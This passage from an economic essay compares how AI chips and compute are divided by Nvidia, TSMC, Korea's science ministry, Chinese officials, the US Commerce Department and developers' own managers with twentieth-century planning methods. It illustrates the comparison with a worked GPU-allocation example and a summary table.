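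These deals do not show who receives chips first in a shortage. The companies have not disclosed any preferential allocation or guaranteed volumes for the SK project. Kan and colleagues expect close partnership to help with access to new chips, which money alone cannot guarantee. SK Hynix, an SK Group affiliate, makes memory that Nvidia needs. Kan and colleagues believe Nvidia has probably secured large volumes of it at favourable prices for 2027, though they caution that the final terms could differ. If so, access to accelerators may depend partly on what a customer can offer besides cash. A frontier developer cannot offer memory, but it can threaten to buy Google's chips instead of Nvidia's.

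TSMC has similar discretion one step earlier in the supply chain. Neither company has to publish its criteria or hear appeals, whereas Korea's ministry had to announce its scores and answer Motif's objection.

### Planning inside a developer

A developer's management faces a smaller version of the planner's problem, but it controls both the chips and the objective. OpenAI used half of its compute for research and training in 2025. If Kan and colleagues are right that selling model access brings the highest return on extra compute, the company could have sold more, at least for a while, by doing less research. Its executives chose not to, which suggests that they valued the models the research would lead to at least as highly as the lost sales.

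Market prices give managers a check on such judgments that Gosplan lacked. When xAI rented its Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic, it gave up machines that its own researchers might have used. Its managers could see from the rent what the machines were worth to another company, and keeping them for an internal project made sense only if they expected the project to be worth more. A ministry that lends GPUs free of charge doesn't learn what users would pay for them, although Korea's ministry knows that renting them costs about 40 billion won per team for six months.

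Managers inside a firm also have the advantage of seeing experimental results as they arrive, and they can move chips the same week without waiting for a formal evaluation. They can share a successful method with every team, because no team is a commercial rival. But teams still compete for chips and can exaggerate what they need, so Google redesigned the budgets in its internal auctions to discourage hoarding.

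### Scores, queues and ceilings

The planning methods of the twentieth century would have required information that none of these authorities appears to have collected. Their actual procedures are simpler:

| Who decides | What they divide | Rule | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean science ministry | GPUs and shared data | Points for finished models, equal loans to survivors | Three teams left, larger programme under way |
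| Chinese central and local officials | Factory capacity | Reported order of preference, Huawei first | Continuing shortage, plans to expand output |
| US Commerce Department | Permission to export | Ceiling, fee and customer checks | H200 sales permitted, overseas data centres newly restricted |
| Nvidia | New accelerators | Undisclosed | More deals with start-ups and governments |
| Developers' managers | Their own compute | Executive judgment, sometimes internal prices | About half for customers at OpenAI in 2025 |

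Korea's points system resembles a planner's objective, since officials set weights in advance and added up the results. But the points measure how good each team's last model was, and a linear program requires an estimate of how much the next one would improve with more chips. Suppose one team scores 70 and would reach 72 with another 200 GPUs, while a second scores 60 and would reach 68. The tournament would give the GPUs to the first team, although they would add four times as many points with the second. The tournament makes more sense if only the best model matters, but in that case equal loans to all the remaining teams are hard to justify.

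China's order of preference has more in common with American wartime priority ratings and the Soviet practice of protecting favoured sectors. It determines who is supplied first, but on its own it cannot ensure that a designer gets enough memory to go with its logic chips. The Controlled Materials Plan did that kind of matching for weapons and metals. In linear-programming terms, the American cap is a constraint without an objective. It limits how much China may buy but does not determine which Chinese or American developer should have the chips.

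Dividing 3,000 GPUs among three teams takes only simple arithmetic once somebody knows what each team would do with more of them, so a lack of computing power did not stop anyone from optimising. Korea's ministry had ten experts, 234 test users and several months for its second round, and used them to grade the models the teams had already built.
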